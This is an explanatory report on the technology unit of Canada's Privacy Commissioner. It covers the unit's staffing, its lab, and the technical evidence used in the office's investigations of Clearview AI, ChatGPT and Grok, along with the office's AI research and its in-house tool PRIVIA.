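# The Technology Analysis Directorate of Canada's Privacy Commissioner and its capacity to examine AI

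## What is the Technology Analysis Directorate?

The Technology Analysis Directorate is the unit of technologists inside the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC), which enforces the country's two federal privacy laws. Its analysts examine apps, devices, malicious software and AI systems for colleagues who investigate complaints, advise organisations or write policy. The analysts also run the OPC's technology lab. The unit has about nine people in an office of more than two hundred.

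The OPC set up the Technology Analysis Directorate to work out what software does with people's data, the kind of analysis needed when the OPC investigates a facial recognition company such as Clearview AI or a chatbot such as ChatGPT. The OPC's public documents seldom record which staff worked on which case, so readers can't assume that a technical finding by the OPC came from the Directorate.

### The office and its powers

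The OPC dates from 1983, when Parliament passed the Privacy Act, the law on how federal institutions handle personal information. Since 2001 the office has also overseen the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), the equivalent law for businesses, and it has a smaller role under Canada's anti-spam law. PIPEDA does not apply in provinces whose own private-sector laws are substantially similar, except to federally regulated businesses and to data that crosses a provincial or national border. Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta have such laws. Their regulators often run joint investigations with the OPC, which are single inquiries in which the offices share evidence and findings.

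The commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, is an agent of Parliament who reports to the House of Commons and the Senate and works independently of the government whose departments he oversees. He investigates complaints from individuals and can open a case himself where he has reasonable grounds. According to the OPC's *Vision, mission, raison d'être and operating context*, part of its plan for 2026-27, he can also summon witnesses, administer oaths and compel the production of evidence. The power to compel evidence matters a good deal for technical work, because the OPC can test an app and watch what it sends, as an outside researcher can, and also demand the company's records of how the app works.

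The commissioner has much less power once an investigation ends. The OPC publishes its conclusions and recommendations in a report of findings. Its *Consolidated issue sheets for a general information session (ETHI)* (2025), a set of briefing notes for a parliamentary committee, acknowledges that the recommendations are not binding. If a company refuses to comply, the commissioner has to ask the Federal Court for an order. Under the Privacy Act, the commissioner can seek an order against a government institution only when someone has been denied access to their information.

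The Facebook case shows how slowly court proceedings can move. In April 2019 the OPC found that Facebook had broken PIPEDA in a matter involving the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook disputed the findings and rejected the recommendations, so the OPC went to court. By June 2021 the court had ruled only on preliminary challenges, according to OPC briefing sheets titled *Certificate of nomination of Daniel Therrien to the position of Privacy Commissioner* (Therrien was Dufresne's predecessor). In one of these challenges, Facebook tried, largely unsuccessfully, to strike out significant parts of the OPC's affidavit evidence. Findings by the office's technologists may face similar challenges.

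### Staff and laboratory

The OPC created the Directorate in 2011. Dufresne described its job in the OPC's *Letter to the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics* (2022), which he wrote after committee members studying police use of spyware asked about his office's capacity to assess new technologies. The Directorate's formal mandate is to follow trends in electronic platforms and digital media, research how technology affects the protection of personal information, and give analysis and guidance on government and commercial systems that store such information. The mandate does not explicitly mention investigations, but they take up a large share of the unit's time.

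The fullest public account of the staff is in the briefing package that officials prepared in June 2022 for Dufresne, then the incoming commissioner. In the chapter on the *Policy and Promotion Sector*, to which the unit then belonged, the OPC gave the Directorate 9.5 full-time equivalents, or FTEs. (One FTE equals one person working full time for a year.) They comprised:

- a director, Martyn Turcotte, in the post since September 2019;
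- eight IT analysts, two of them at the senior IT-04 grade, four at IT-03 and two at IT-02;
- half an administrative assistant, whom the Directorate shared with the team that advises federal institutions.

The unit had no vacancies, while the OPC as a whole had 18 among its 215 FTEs. The unit made up a little over 4% of the office. The communications directorate had 28 FTEs and the policy and research directorate had 23.

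In his letter that August, Dufresne said the analysts' skills included reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by taking it apart), digital forensics, malware analysis, dark web monitoring, and AI and machine learning. But only two months earlier, the briefing package had mentioned a recruitment process for AI as an example of the Directorate's need to hire experts. The unit probably already had some AI knowledge, since it had tested an AI product in 2020-21, but in mid-2022 the OPC was still adding to it.

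The lab was new or newly rebuilt that year, since the Directorate was still expanding and modernising it in June 2021. It is in a secure room, and its computers are separate from the OPC's corporate network. This separation is sensible because an analyst who runs malicious software to study it needs to keep it away from the office's case files.

In its 2022 package, the OPC described a lab equipped for much more than malware analysis, including forensic analysis, PIPEDA investigations, anti-spam cases and research projects. Analysts can examine chips and printed circuit boards, debug chips, reverse-engineer devices, and test smart home products and other connected devices. They can also test "artificial intelligence projects", a phrase the OPC did not explain. The OPC described the hardware work in detail but gave no comparable detail about AI. For example, it did not say how much computing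 power the lab has, or whether analysts could run a large model themselves or only query one over the internet.

According to the OPC's *Issue sheets on the Study of challenges posed by AI* (2026), employees may use third-party AI services for work only to evaluate them as part of an investigation, or where the office's own guidance and policies allow it.

### Who asks for help, and how often

The Directorate works largely on request. In 2022 it took requests for technology support from every directorate in the OPC's two operating sectors, the Compliance Sector and the Policy and Promotion Sector. An investigator examining a data breach could send one, as could an adviser reviewing a new government app or a policy analyst drafting guidance on biometrics. The package contains no rule for deciding whose request comes first.

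In the 2021 sheets, the OPC credited the Directorate with assessing contact-tracing technologies from around the world and COVID Alert, the federal exposure-notification app. The Directorate also supported the investigations of Cadillac Fairview, a shopping mall company that had used facial analysis on visitors, and of a data breach at the financial group Desjardins. Under the federal programme Innovative Solutions Canada, it tested an AI-powered platform for people who care for someone with an intellectual or developmental disability. The platform consisted of a mobile app, a wearable device and supporting software written in Python.

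The OPC published request counts for two fiscal years, which in the Canadian government run from April to March.

| | 2020-21 | 2021-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests carried over from the year before | not stated | 65 |
| New requests | 159 | 119 |
| Share from Policy and Promotion | 45% | 50% |
| Share from Compliance | 46% | 38% |
| Internal technical support | 9% | 10% |
| Other | none listed | 2% |

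Compliance and policy made up almost equal shares of the unit's work in the first year. In the second year, new requests fell by a quarter and the work shifted towards policy and advice. The OPC gave no reason for either change. It is unclear whether the 2021-22 percentages describe the 119 new requests or all the files open that year.

The two sets of figures do not quite match. The Directorate had closed 67% of the 159 requests by the time of the June 2021 sheets, which leaves about 52 open, but the 2022 package lists 65 carried over on April 1, 2021. The difference may simply be older files, or requests that the analysts closed during the spring.

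The directorate had 184 files in 2021-22, 65 old requests and 119 new ones. That is an average of 23 for each of its eight analysts, not counting the director and the shared assistant.

This is a rough measure of workload. A request might be a question that an analyst can answer in an afternoon or a forensic examination of a device that takes several months, and each counts as one request. Several analysts may work on one file. The OPC did not report how many of the 184 requests the analysts closed by the end of the year. The number also doesn't measure whether the analysis was right, whether it arrived in time to be useful, or whether it changed an investigator's conclusion. A unit that gave quick, shallow answers would look more productive on this measure than one that took its time.

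In its October 2025 sheets, the OPC reported that the unit had supported 37 compliance investigations and 37 promotion engagements during 2024-25. This total of 74 is not comparable with the earlier 184 requests, because one investigation can produce many requests and the new count leaves out internal support.

The 37 investigations do give a rough idea of how much of the OPC's casework the technologists see. In the same year, the office closed 438 PIPEDA complaints and 1,317 Privacy Act complaints, more than half of them through early resolution, a quicker process based on mediation. The 37 investigations equal about 2% of that total, though the comparison is loose because some of them may not have closed that year. Most complaints are evidently handled without a technologist, and many probably don't need one, such as those about a late reply to an access request.

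### Where the unit sits now

The technologists have moved at least twice within the OPC. Before 2018 they came under the office's senior lawyer. An undated entry on myparliament.ca, a website about Canada's Parliament, lists Patricia Kosseim as Senior General Counsel and head of the "Legal Services, Policy, Research and Technology Analysis Branch".

In 2018 the OPC reorganised to focus on giving institutions and businesses practical, early advice. Under the new structure the Directorate, which studied other organisations' technology, belonged to the Policy and Promotion Sector, along with the two advisory teams, the policy researchers and the communications staff. An information management and IT directorate in the Corporate Management Sector maintained the OPC's own technology. The 2022 chart shows the two sectors under different deputy commissioners.

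That separation has since narrowed. As of August 2026, the OPC's *Organizational Structure* page lists technology analysis under the Enabling Services Sector, in the same phrase as information management and alongside human resources, finance and general administration. Investigators and advisers are now in the Compliance Promotion and Enforcement Sector, and policy researchers are in Legal Services and Policy, so the technologists no longer share a sector with any of the colleagues whose cases and guidance they support.

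The exact date of the move is unclear. In 2023 the OPC created a new executive post, Chief Services and Digital Officer, to carry out what its *Issue sheets on the 2024-25 Main Estimates* (2024) call a digital vision and agenda. A wider restructuring took effect in April 2025, and by October 2025 Corporate Services was the lead for the briefing sheet on the technology lab. The technologists could have moved to Corporate Services at any of these steps.

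The OPC has not published enough to show whether the Directorate's move from Policy and Promotion to the administrative side of the office matters. A central pool can serve every sector evenly, and the Directorate already took requests from all of them before the move. But the office's own IT needs could crowd out casework. In 2025 the unit was still doing internal jobs, including ad hoc security assessments of OPC systems. Internal support made up only about a tenth of requests in 2020-21 and 2021-22, and no later figure shows whether the share has grown since the move.

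The unit still exists, though apparently under another name. In October 2025 the OPC called it the Technology Analysis Division, keeping the abbreviation TAD. The 2026 page mentions the function but does not name a directorate, a division or a head. Turcotte is the last director the OPC named in these documents, in June 2022, so he may no longer lead the unit.

The latest public staffing figure, also from October 2025, is nine FTEs, most of them with backgrounds in computer science. The OPC gave no breakdown by grade, so the drop from 9.5 may reflect only the loss of the half-time assistant. The unit had not grown, although the OPC announced in May 2024 that it was strengthening its technology-analysis function by hiring staff with expertise in AI and generative AI, and described its needs in that area as "exponential". It repeated the point in the October 2025 sheets. New hires may have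 replaced people who left, and the mix of skills may have changed a good deal. In February 2026 the OPC claimed "established expertise in AI" for the office as a whole and wrote of concentrating on retention and training, but did not give a number for its technologists.

Bill C-36, which was still before Parliament in September 2026 according to Rijo (2026), in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, would replace PIPEDA. The OPC noted in a June 2026 statement that the bill would transfer its private-sector responsibilities to a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada. The OPC would keep the Privacy Act and concentrate on the public sector, according to IAPP's *Canada's Bill C-36 introduces privacy reforms, enforcement changes*. Since the OPC equipped its lab partly for PIPEDA investigations, someone would then have to decide which of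 the two bodies gets the lab and its nine staff.

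## What technical evidence did the AI investigations rest on?

In its largest AI investigation, into ChatGPT, the OPC relied mainly on what OpenAI told it and used its own lab to test what an ordinary user could see. The earlier facial recognition cases and the later Grok case relied on different mixes of evidence.

A regulator's own test doesn't depend on the company being honest or well informed, and other people can repeat it. But from outside, the regulator can observe only what the product shows. To learn anything else, such as what a training dataset contains or how an internal filter works, it has to inspect the company's systems or rely on what the company says. The company may be wrong about its own systems, as happened in the first of these cases.

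### Cadillac Fairview's mall cameras

Cadillac Fairview put small cameras in the digital directories at 12 Canadian malls. Software picked out the faces of people in view, took temporary images of them and estimated each person's age range and gender. The company said it wanted to analyse its visitors, not identify them, and did not keep the images.

The software converted the images into face templates before deleting them. In October 2020 the OPC and the Alberta and British Columbia regulators reported that a contractor had kept about 5 million of these templates in a database.

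A face template is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a picture of a face. Developers train the network on many photos of the same people until it produces similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. To compare two faces, the software calculates the distance between their lists. One common method is to take the difference at each position, square it, add up the squares and take the square root. If the distance is below a threshold that the operator has chosen, the software reports a match. A looser threshold finds more true matches but also wrongly matches more strangers who look alike. Because the comparison uses only the numbers, a template can still help identify someone after the photo is deleted.

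The 5 million templates were in the contractor's storage, so nobody could have found them by examining a mall directory or standing in front of its camera. Cadillac Fairview said it had not known the database existed, so investigators could not have relied on its assurances either. The OPC's 2021 briefing notes do not record which part of the analysis the Directorate's staff did.

### Clearview AI

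Clearview AI, an American company, sold a search engine for faces, mainly to police. It worked in four steps:

1. Clearview's software copied, or "scraped", photos of faces from public websites, including social media, and kept the address of each page.
2. The software computed a face template for each face and stored it.
3. A customer uploaded a photo of an unknown person, and the software computed a template from that photo too.
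4. The software compared the new template with the stored ones and returned the matching photos, with links to the pages they came from.

The links made the tool so powerful, since a social media page often gives a person's name. When the OPC and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published their findings in February 2021, Clearview had collected more than 3 billion images, and 48 Canadian organisations had held accounts.

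The dispute with Clearview was mainly legal. Clearview did not deny scraping faces, which was the basis of its product. It argued that it needed no consent for photos on public websites and that Canadian law did not apply to it. The regulators rejected both arguments and recommended that it leave the Canadian market, stop collecting images of people in Canada and delete those it had. Clearview refused, and that December the provincial regulators, which can issue binding orders, did so. The court cases were still running in May 2026, according to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), and they depend partly on what counts as "publicly available" information.

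In June 2021 the OPC found that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), a Clearview customer, had broken the Privacy Act by using the tool. The RCMP had at first wrongly told the OPC that it was not using Clearview.

### ChatGPT: what the regulators could inspect

The OPC opened its ChatGPT investigation in April 2023, after someone complained that OpenAI had used their personal information without consent. A month later, the OPC and the same three provincial regulators replaced that case with a joint investigation. Their findings, published on May 6, 2026, cover GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the case began. OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, according to the OPC's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). The regulators did not test any later model.

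OpenAI built the two models in two stages. In pre-training, a model processes a vast amount of text, broken into words or parts of words called tokens, and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until it becomes good at predicting the next token. In fine-tuning, OpenAI adjusted the weights further, using example answers written by human trainers, their rankings of alternative answers, and some of its users' conversations.

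The regulators asked to examine OpenAI's systems, but OpenAI refused, citing security, confidentiality and operational reasons. The regulators relied instead on long written submissions from OpenAI's lawyers, interviews with several employees, and tests that the investigative team ran in the OPC's lab between November 2023 and May 2024. They also read press articles and outside studies, but used them for context and not as evidence for their findings.

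The Directorate runs that lab, so its staff were probably involved. But the regulators mention only "technical analysts" on the investigative team and do not say which office or unit the analysts came from.

The testers used ChatGPT as a customer would. They created accounts, read the notices, downloaded their data and tried to work out which people ChatGPT treated as public figures. This made the evidence much stronger on some questions than on others.

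| Question | Regulators' own evidence | OpenAI's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What was in the training data? | None from inside the systems | Description of sources and exclusions |
| Did users get proper warnings? | Lab tests of notices and settings | Wording and dates of notices |
| How often was ChatGPT wrong about people? | Individual examples, no error rate | No general measurement for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 |
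| Could users get their account data? | Lab tests of the export tool | Description of the request process |
| Did correction and deletion work? | No test described | Description of blocking and filtering |
| Does the new privacy filter work? | No test described | Results of internal evaluations |

### Training data and the new filter

OpenAI told the regulators that its training data contained trillions of words. It said that more than 99% of the pre-training data came from publicly accessible websites and the rest from licensed sources such as news outlets, but the regulators could not verify these proportions.

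OpenAI told the regulators that it had removed duplicates, spam, pirated material and hate speech from its data and, starting with GPT-4, some websites that exist to compile personal details. It confirmed that it had not screened out social media or websites aimed at children. From this the regulators concluded that the data "necessarily included" sensitive information, such as people's medical details and political beliefs.

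That is a strong inference, because it is hard to see how anyone could collect social media and forum posts on this scale without picking up such details. But it doesn't show how many were collected, which only an inspection or a sample could have established. OpenAI argued that any personal information was incidental to its aim of teaching the models language. The regulators accepted that aim as legitimate but found the collection too broad.

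In response to the preliminary findings, OpenAI said that it had built a tool to detect and mask personal details, such as the names and phone numbers of private individuals, before training. It gave the regulators results from two evaluations:

- On a public set of about 300,000 artificial text samples, the tool found 98 to 99% of the personal details, with a false positive rate of 3 to 6%. OpenAI had first tuned the tool on a small part of the same set.
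- On 80,000 artificial chat excerpts that human annotators had labelled, OpenAI reported that the tool agreed closely with the annotators and did far better than the outside company's filter it had used before. OpenAI said the new tool detected 25% more identifiers than the old one and cut false positives by over 96%.

These results are good, but they probably overstate the tool's accuracy. Real web pages are messier than artificial samples, and a tool usually does better on a test set after training on part of it. Small error rates also matter at this scale. If a dataset contained a billion personal details, a tool that missed 1 to 2% of them would leave 10 to 20 million unmasked.

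The OPC accepted that the filter, along with OpenAI's other measures, could significantly reduce the risk. It wrote that this conclusion rested on OpenAI's representations and on its expectation that the company would keep improving its safeguards. It also acknowledged that future training data would probably still contain some private individuals' information.

### Consent

OpenAI argued that it had implied consent, which a company can infer from the circumstances without asking. The OPC, Alberta and British Columbia disagreed, for reasons that did not require a technical test. Implied consent generally does not cover sensitive information or uses that people would not reasonably expect, and someone who posted on a forum years before ChatGPT existed could not have expected their post to train it. Much of the information was also posted by someone other than the person it described.

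The lab work mattered more for users' own conversations. OpenAI said it warned people not to share sensitive information because it might use their chats for training. The testers found that account holders saw the warning only once, when they signed up. People using the free version without an account saw it after they had typed their first prompt and received an answer. The testers also saw OpenAI change its settings during the investigation. Until April 2024, users who opted out of training through their account settings also lost their chat history, which the regulators called a deceptive design.

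OpenAI's evidence also changed one finding in the company's favour. Quebec's regulator had provisionally found the warnings inadequate for all users, but it withdrew that criticism for account holders and app users after OpenAI pointed to an additional notice they saw. It maintained the criticism for people using the free web version without an account. Separately, it found that Quebec law required OpenAI to switch off training on users' chats by default.

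### Accuracy

In nine internal evaluations by OpenAI on subjects such as history, maths and code, GPT-4 was about 70 to 80% accurate, and GPT-3.5 averaged 19 percentage points lower. The regulators took this to mean that between 20 and 50% of answers were wrong, depending on the model and subject.

OpenAI objected that these evaluations did not measure the accuracy of the whole system, or of statements about people. The objection is fair, since errors on maths problems are a poor guide to how often ChatGPT invents a criminal record. But when the regulators asked for an accuracy figure for statements about people, OpenAI had none for these models. It cited an outside study that found a 3% hallucination rate (the rate at which a model makes things up) when ChatGPT summarised documents supplied to it, which is a much easier task. OpenAI then confirmed that it had never assessed the general accuracy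 of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's statements about individuals. Its only evaluations in this area concerned false criminal claims.

In one lab test, ChatGPT wrongly told a tester that an academic had worked on a particular research project, and repeated the error when the tester asked it to confirm. The permanent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes was in small grey type at the bottom of the page, away from the answers. GPT-3.5 gave no sources, so users had no practical way to check its statements about a person. GPT-4 sometimes searched the web and gave links, which made checking easier, but with web search it disclosed more personal information than GPT-3.5 did in response to the same questions.

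The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta and its partners did not publish an error rate from these tests, and the examples could not show how often ChatGPT gives incorrect information about people. The examples are sufficient to support their finding that OpenAI had not measured the accuracy of personal information or given users enough help to judge it.

OpenAI has since published some measurements for other models. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people designed to provoke hallucinations, accuracy ranged from 15.5% to 70% and averaged 41% when the models could not search the web. Later evaluations of GPT-5-Thinking found hallucination rates of 0.7 to 1.0% with web search and 1.1 to 3.7% without it. The two sets of results are not directly comparable because the tests and models differ. The biography test in the later set also used notable people, about whom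 there is plenty of text to learn from, so it provides little evidence of how the model handles someone with a common name and a few old forum posts.

### Access, correction and deletion

The testers tried OpenAI's tool for exporting account data. It produced a compressed folder of files with names such as "model_comparisons.json", which take some technical skill to open and are very hard to read. The regulators could not understand some of the contents, so they could not tell whether the export was complete. The export also included no information about third parties that might have received the user's data.

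Getting information out of the training data is harder. OpenAI said it has no index of people and provides access only when it can tie the information to the person asking, such as by an email address or phone number. Otherwise it will say only whether the person's name appears. It gave the regulators no figures on how often it can tie information to people who ask for corrections.

OpenAI said that it cannot feasibly remove one person's information from a trained model. It explained that the model does not store copies of the texts it learned from. Each text slightly changes the weights, later training changes them again, and no record links a given text to a given change. OpenAI instead adds the person's verified details, such as their name, to a blocklist. It filters prompts and answers for those details and leaves them out of future training. The information may still influence the model,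 but ChatGPT should no longer display it.

The regulators did not describe any attempt to get past the blocklist, for example with a misspelled name or an indirect question. OpenAI also said it had trained the models to refuse requests for private information, and that this training was 98% effective for GPT-3.5 and 100% effective for GPT-4 in an internal evaluation. The regulators noted that OpenAI had provided nothing to corroborate those figures. They were also concerned that OpenAI had no measure of whether the models would disclose opinions or rumours about people.

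Even so, the OPC accepted that OpenAI's newer measures, such as the training filter and more precise blocking, now gave people an adequate way to request correction and deletion.

### What OpenAI disputed and changed

OpenAI disagreed with the findings and maintained that it complied with the law in most respects. It also argued that the regulators had no authority over anything it did before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, which would have excluded much of the original data collection. The regulators rejected this argument, partly because OpenAI acknowledged that it had used Canadians' information to develop the product.

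OpenAI still introduced a formal retention policy and a web search feature that shows sources, in addition to the filter. It also promised clearer notices, more readable data exports and quarterly progress reports backed by evidence, with the last fixed deadlines in early November 2026. But its list of new commitments left out two important recommendations from the regulators, that it stop collecting training data from sources with significant personal information, such as social media and forums, and that it show users how accurate ChatGPT's statements about people were.

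The OPC declared the case "conditionally resolved". Alberta and British Columbia left it unresolved, and Quebec left the consent and retention issues unresolved. In its *Backgrounder*, the OPC attributed the different outcomes to differences between the laws. Scassa makes the same point about consent in *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings*, noting that the Alberta and British Columbia laws have no "implied consent" of the federal kind and that OpenAI did not meet their narrower tests. Alberta and British Columbia held that safeguards like OpenAI's new ones could not make up for missing consent, so the federal outcome depends most on whether those safeguards work as OpenAI says.

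### Grok's image generator

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI and built into the social media platform X. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, news organisations reported that people were using it to make sexualised deepfake images of real people. On January 15 the OPC announced that it was expanding an existing investigation into X Corp., the platform's operator, and opening a related one into xAI.

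The Privacy Commissioner's office published its findings on June 11, less than five months later. The companies had broken PIPEDA and launched the image tool without proper safeguards, according to the news release *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026).

The best-known figure in the case came from outside the OPC's lab. Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* reported that Dufresne said Grok had at one point generated well over 6,000 sexualised images an hour, a figure he attributed to "researchers". The other widely quoted figure, of millions of explicit deepfakes, came from news reports, as the OPC acknowledged in its findings, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). The two figures are compatible only if the surge lasted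 a while, since Grok would have needed about two weeks to produce 2 million images at 6,000 an hour.

A count of images is good evidence that the safeguards were failing, and a regulator can use it without access to xAI's systems. It is less helpful for judging whether a fix worked, since the number of images might fall because the new controls work, or because users have lost interest or moved to private channels. To tell these apart, someone has to try the kinds of prompts that worked before or examine the companies' own records of blocked requests.

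The companies made some changes, which the OPC considered insufficient, according to FIPA's *privacy commissioner says grok deepfakes violated canadian privacy law* (2026). Dufresne said he had recommended, among other things, suspending the tool in the meantime. A suspension would protect people without the OPC first having to establish which of the new controls worked.

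## What technical research and tools has the office produced?

The OPC has produced explanatory notes and blog posts about technology, policy papers with other regulators, an online tool for judging data breaches, and PRIVIA, an AI service for its own staff. It also pays outside researchers. Most of its own research explains or reviews technology that others have tested. The OPC seems to have published original tests of AI models only as part of investigations, such as the one into ChatGPT.

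### Notes and tests by the Directorate

The clearest examples of the Directorate's own writing are briefing notes from May 2022, when the commissioner was due to appear before a parliamentary committee studying facial recognition. The OPC's *Study of the Use and Impact of Facial Recognition Technology Issue Sheets* contains 23 notes and lists the unit that prepared each one. The Directorate alone wrote one note on how the technology works and another on its uses and security. It wrote a third, on accuracy and bias, with the policy directorate.

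In the security note, the Directorate distinguished between identification and verification. To identify someone, software compares their face with every face in a database, whereas to verify someone, it compares their face only with the stored image of the person they claim to be, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. Identification usually requires one organisation to hold everyone's data, which makes a breach more damaging and new uses of the data more tempting. Verification can happen on the person's own device. The Directorate considered this safer but warned that local systems can also be attacked or put to new uses.

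The risk of a wrong match also grows with the number of comparisons. If software wrongly matched one pair of strangers in a million, a phone making one comparison would rarely produce a wrong match, but a search of the 3 billion images that Clearview held in 2021 could return about 3,000.

In the accuracy note, the two directorates cited outside studies showing rapid progress. Most algorithms tested in 2018 beat the best one from 2013, and the best from 2020 was substantially better than any from 2018. Many algorithms still had error rates that differed across racial and gender groups, although some of the best showed "undetectable" differences in tests.

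The note attributed the bias mainly to training data that lacked diversity. Algorithms developed in China tended to do better on East Asian faces than on Eastern European ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. This is good evidence that the bias isn't built into the technology, though developers in different countries may differ in more than their training data.

The directorates also advised examining the face database and the people who review the matches, as well as the algorithm. If a police database overrepresents one group, searches will return its members more often and lead to more surveillance of them, even if the algorithm is accurate. This point is useful to a regulator, but the notes contain no measurements by the OPC itself.

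The Directorate has also done hands-on work, including its test of the AI platform for caregivers under Innovative Solutions Canada. The OPC apparently never published the analysts' method or results, so it is unclear how thoroughly they examined the AI.

### Synthetic data

The OPC also publishes a technology blog called Tech-Know. Its October 2022 announcement of a post on synthetic data, *New privacy Tech-know blog* (2022), does not name the unit that wrote the post. The technologists are the most likely authors, but the OPC's policy staff also write about technology.

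York University's *Synthetic Data* quotes the OPC's definition of synthetic data as "fake data produced by an algorithm" and meant to keep the statistical properties of real data. For example, a hospital that wants to share patient records with researchers could use software to find patterns in the real records, such as how common diabetes is at each age and which drugs diabetics take. The software would then generate records for invented patients that follow the same patterns. Researchers could study the links between age, illness and treatment without seeing a real patient's file.

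Older methods of de-identification keep the real records but remove or blur details such as names and birth dates. People can sometimes still be identified by matching the remaining details against another dataset. The OPC concluded that synthetic data has advantages over these methods but raises "a unique set of issues and concerns", according to a news summary by IAPP (2022), an association of privacy professionals.

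Generating artificial records involves a well-known trade-off between privacy and usefulness. Software that follows the real data very closely may reproduce the record of an unusual patient, such as the only 95-year-old in town with a rare disease. Software that follows the data less closely protects that patient better but may lose the rare cases that researchers most need. So a company can't assume that a dataset is anonymous just because its records are artificial.

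Synthetic data is one of several privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people use data while revealing less about individuals. In an October 2025 submission on Canada's AI strategy, the OPC argued that these technologies could give AI developers access to better training data while keeping personal information confidential.

### Work by other OPC staff

By February 2026, when Dufresne appeared before a parliamentary committee studying AI, the policy directorate was leading most of the briefing notes on the subject. One of these, a basic explanation of different kinds of AI, listed the image generator Stable Diffusion as a Midjourney product, though it comes from another company, Stability AI. The mistake is small, but a technologist would probably have caught it. Corporate staff led the notes on the OPC's AI expertise and on PRIVIA. The technologists may have contributed to those, since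 they were on the corporate side of the office by then.

The OPC has done some useful research without a lab. In December 2025 it reviewed the federal government's new public register of AI systems and estimated that at least 10 to 15 of the 402 systems probably involved personal information and were unknown to the OPC. It planned to contact the institutions responsible.

The OPC's breach response unit developed its breach-risk tool with a consulting firm. Businesses must report a breach if it creates a "real risk of significant harm", and the tool helps them judge this from factors such as the sensitivity of the information and the likelihood of misuse. The OPC did not describe the tool as AI.

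The public version took much longer than planned. OPC staff began using the tool in March 2022, and the OPC's *Key Operational Activities*, from that June's briefing package, set a target of late 2022 for a public release. In January 2025 Dufresne was still promising it within weeks. A year later it was on the OPC's website. The breach team had planned to ask the OPC's lawyers how open to be about the tool's algorithm, because the office was calling on companies to be more open about theirs.

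### Work with other regulators

In September 2025 the OPC published *Synthetic media in the digital landscape* with the three other federal bodies in the Canadian Digital Regulators Forum: the Competition Bureau, the Copyright Board and the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission. The paper covers images, video, audio and text made with AI, including deepfakes. Dufresne chaired the forum while its members developed the paper.

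The paper is mainly an overview of how different countries regulate synthetic media. The OPC's part covered the use of personal information to make such media, according to the OPC's 2025-26 annual report, *Championing privacy in the age of AI* (2026). For example, a developer may need many recordings of someone to imitate the tone and rhythm of their voice. The OPC also considered whether a fake image or recording can itself be personal information, and concluded that privacy law would probably apply when it is. It treated making sexual images of someone without their consent as a "no-go zone", a use that the law would not allow.

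These conclusions anticipated the Grok case, which became public a few months later. But the paper was about the law, so it did not require testing how easily a particular image generator would produce a deepfake.

The OPC has collected original data with other regulators on how online services treat children. In November 2025 it joined 26 privacy authorities in checking 876 websites and apps used by children. They found that more services required personal information for full access than in a similar exercise in 2015. The 2025 exercise did not measure how AI models behave.

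### Research the OPC paid for

Since 2004 the OPC has funded outside research and public education through its Contributions Program, which has up to $500,000 a year. Only non-profit organisations, such as universities and civil society groups, can apply. OPC employees judge the proposals on merit. The office received 46 proposals for 2026-27.

The grants are small, with a limit of $50,000 per project in 2022, when researchers had to start and finish within one fiscal year. The limit has since risen to $100,000. The OPC chose seven projects for 2025-26, an average of about $71,000 each if it spent the whole budget. A grant of that size is enough for a literature review, a survey or a modest set of experiments, but a one-year project can't follow an AI model through several years of updates.

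The programme draws its authority from PIPEDA, so in 2022 it could fund only research on private-sector privacy, not a study of a government department's AI system. If Parliament passes Bill C-36 and replaces PIPEDA, the programme will need a new legal basis.

Several of the projects concern AI. *Large Language Models and the Disappearing Private Sphere* (2024), led by Catherine Stinson at Queen's University, reviewed the technical, ethical and policy implications of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In 2024-25 the OPC funded projects on generative AI and young Canadians and on AI meant to detect children's emotions, as well as *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Privacy Protection* at the University of Ottawa. The benchmarking project is the most likely to include experiments on AI models, because benchmarking usually means giving several models the same tasks and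 comparing their scores.

Any such experiments would belong to the university. The OPC funded a study of synthetic data and attached a disclaimer saying that the opinions were the authors' own. Its *Privacy and artificial intelligence (AI)* page lists studies it funded under the heading "Privacy research on AI". The two most recent funding rounds were on smart devices and online gaming.

The OPC also commissioned a legal report from Ignacio Cofone, a law professor, on how PIPEDA should deal with AI. Cofone (2026) later supported most of the government's proposed changes to the Privacy Act in *Privacy Act Reform for the Age of AI*, but argued that some relied on a "collection-centred model that technology has transcended". The objection matters for AI because software can infer new facts from old data, such as an illness from a person's purchases. A rule that applies only when an institution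 collects information may miss these later inferences. By 2022 the OPC was recommending that privacy law treat them as personal information.

### PRIVIA

PRIVIA came out of an internal AI strategy that the OPC launched in October 2024. In January 2025, the Technology Analysis Division was studying how employees could use AI safely, according to *Remarks by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada at the Access to Information* (Dufresne, 2025). A year later, *Remarks by the Privacy Commissioner at Access to Information and Privacy Communities* (Dufresne, 2026) credited "our technology team" with developing PRIVIA. The Division therefore probably had a part in it, but "our technology team" could also include the staff who run the OPC's own computer systems.

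The OPC bought high-performance servers for PRIVIA and keeps the service in-house, so employees do not have to send their work to an outside AI company. It has called PRIVIA its own large language model but has not publicly named the underlying model. The team probably adapted one that anyone can download, since training a capable model from scratch would take far more money and staff than the OPC has.

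The OPC began piloting the first version in autumn 2025 for low-risk tasks, such as summarising public documents that contain no personal information. The OPC did not train it on internal data, and it does not make decisions about people or serve the public. Before the pilot, the OPC carried out a privacy impact assessment, a study of how a project could harm people's privacy and how to prevent that harm. The OPC promised further assessments as it adds functions.

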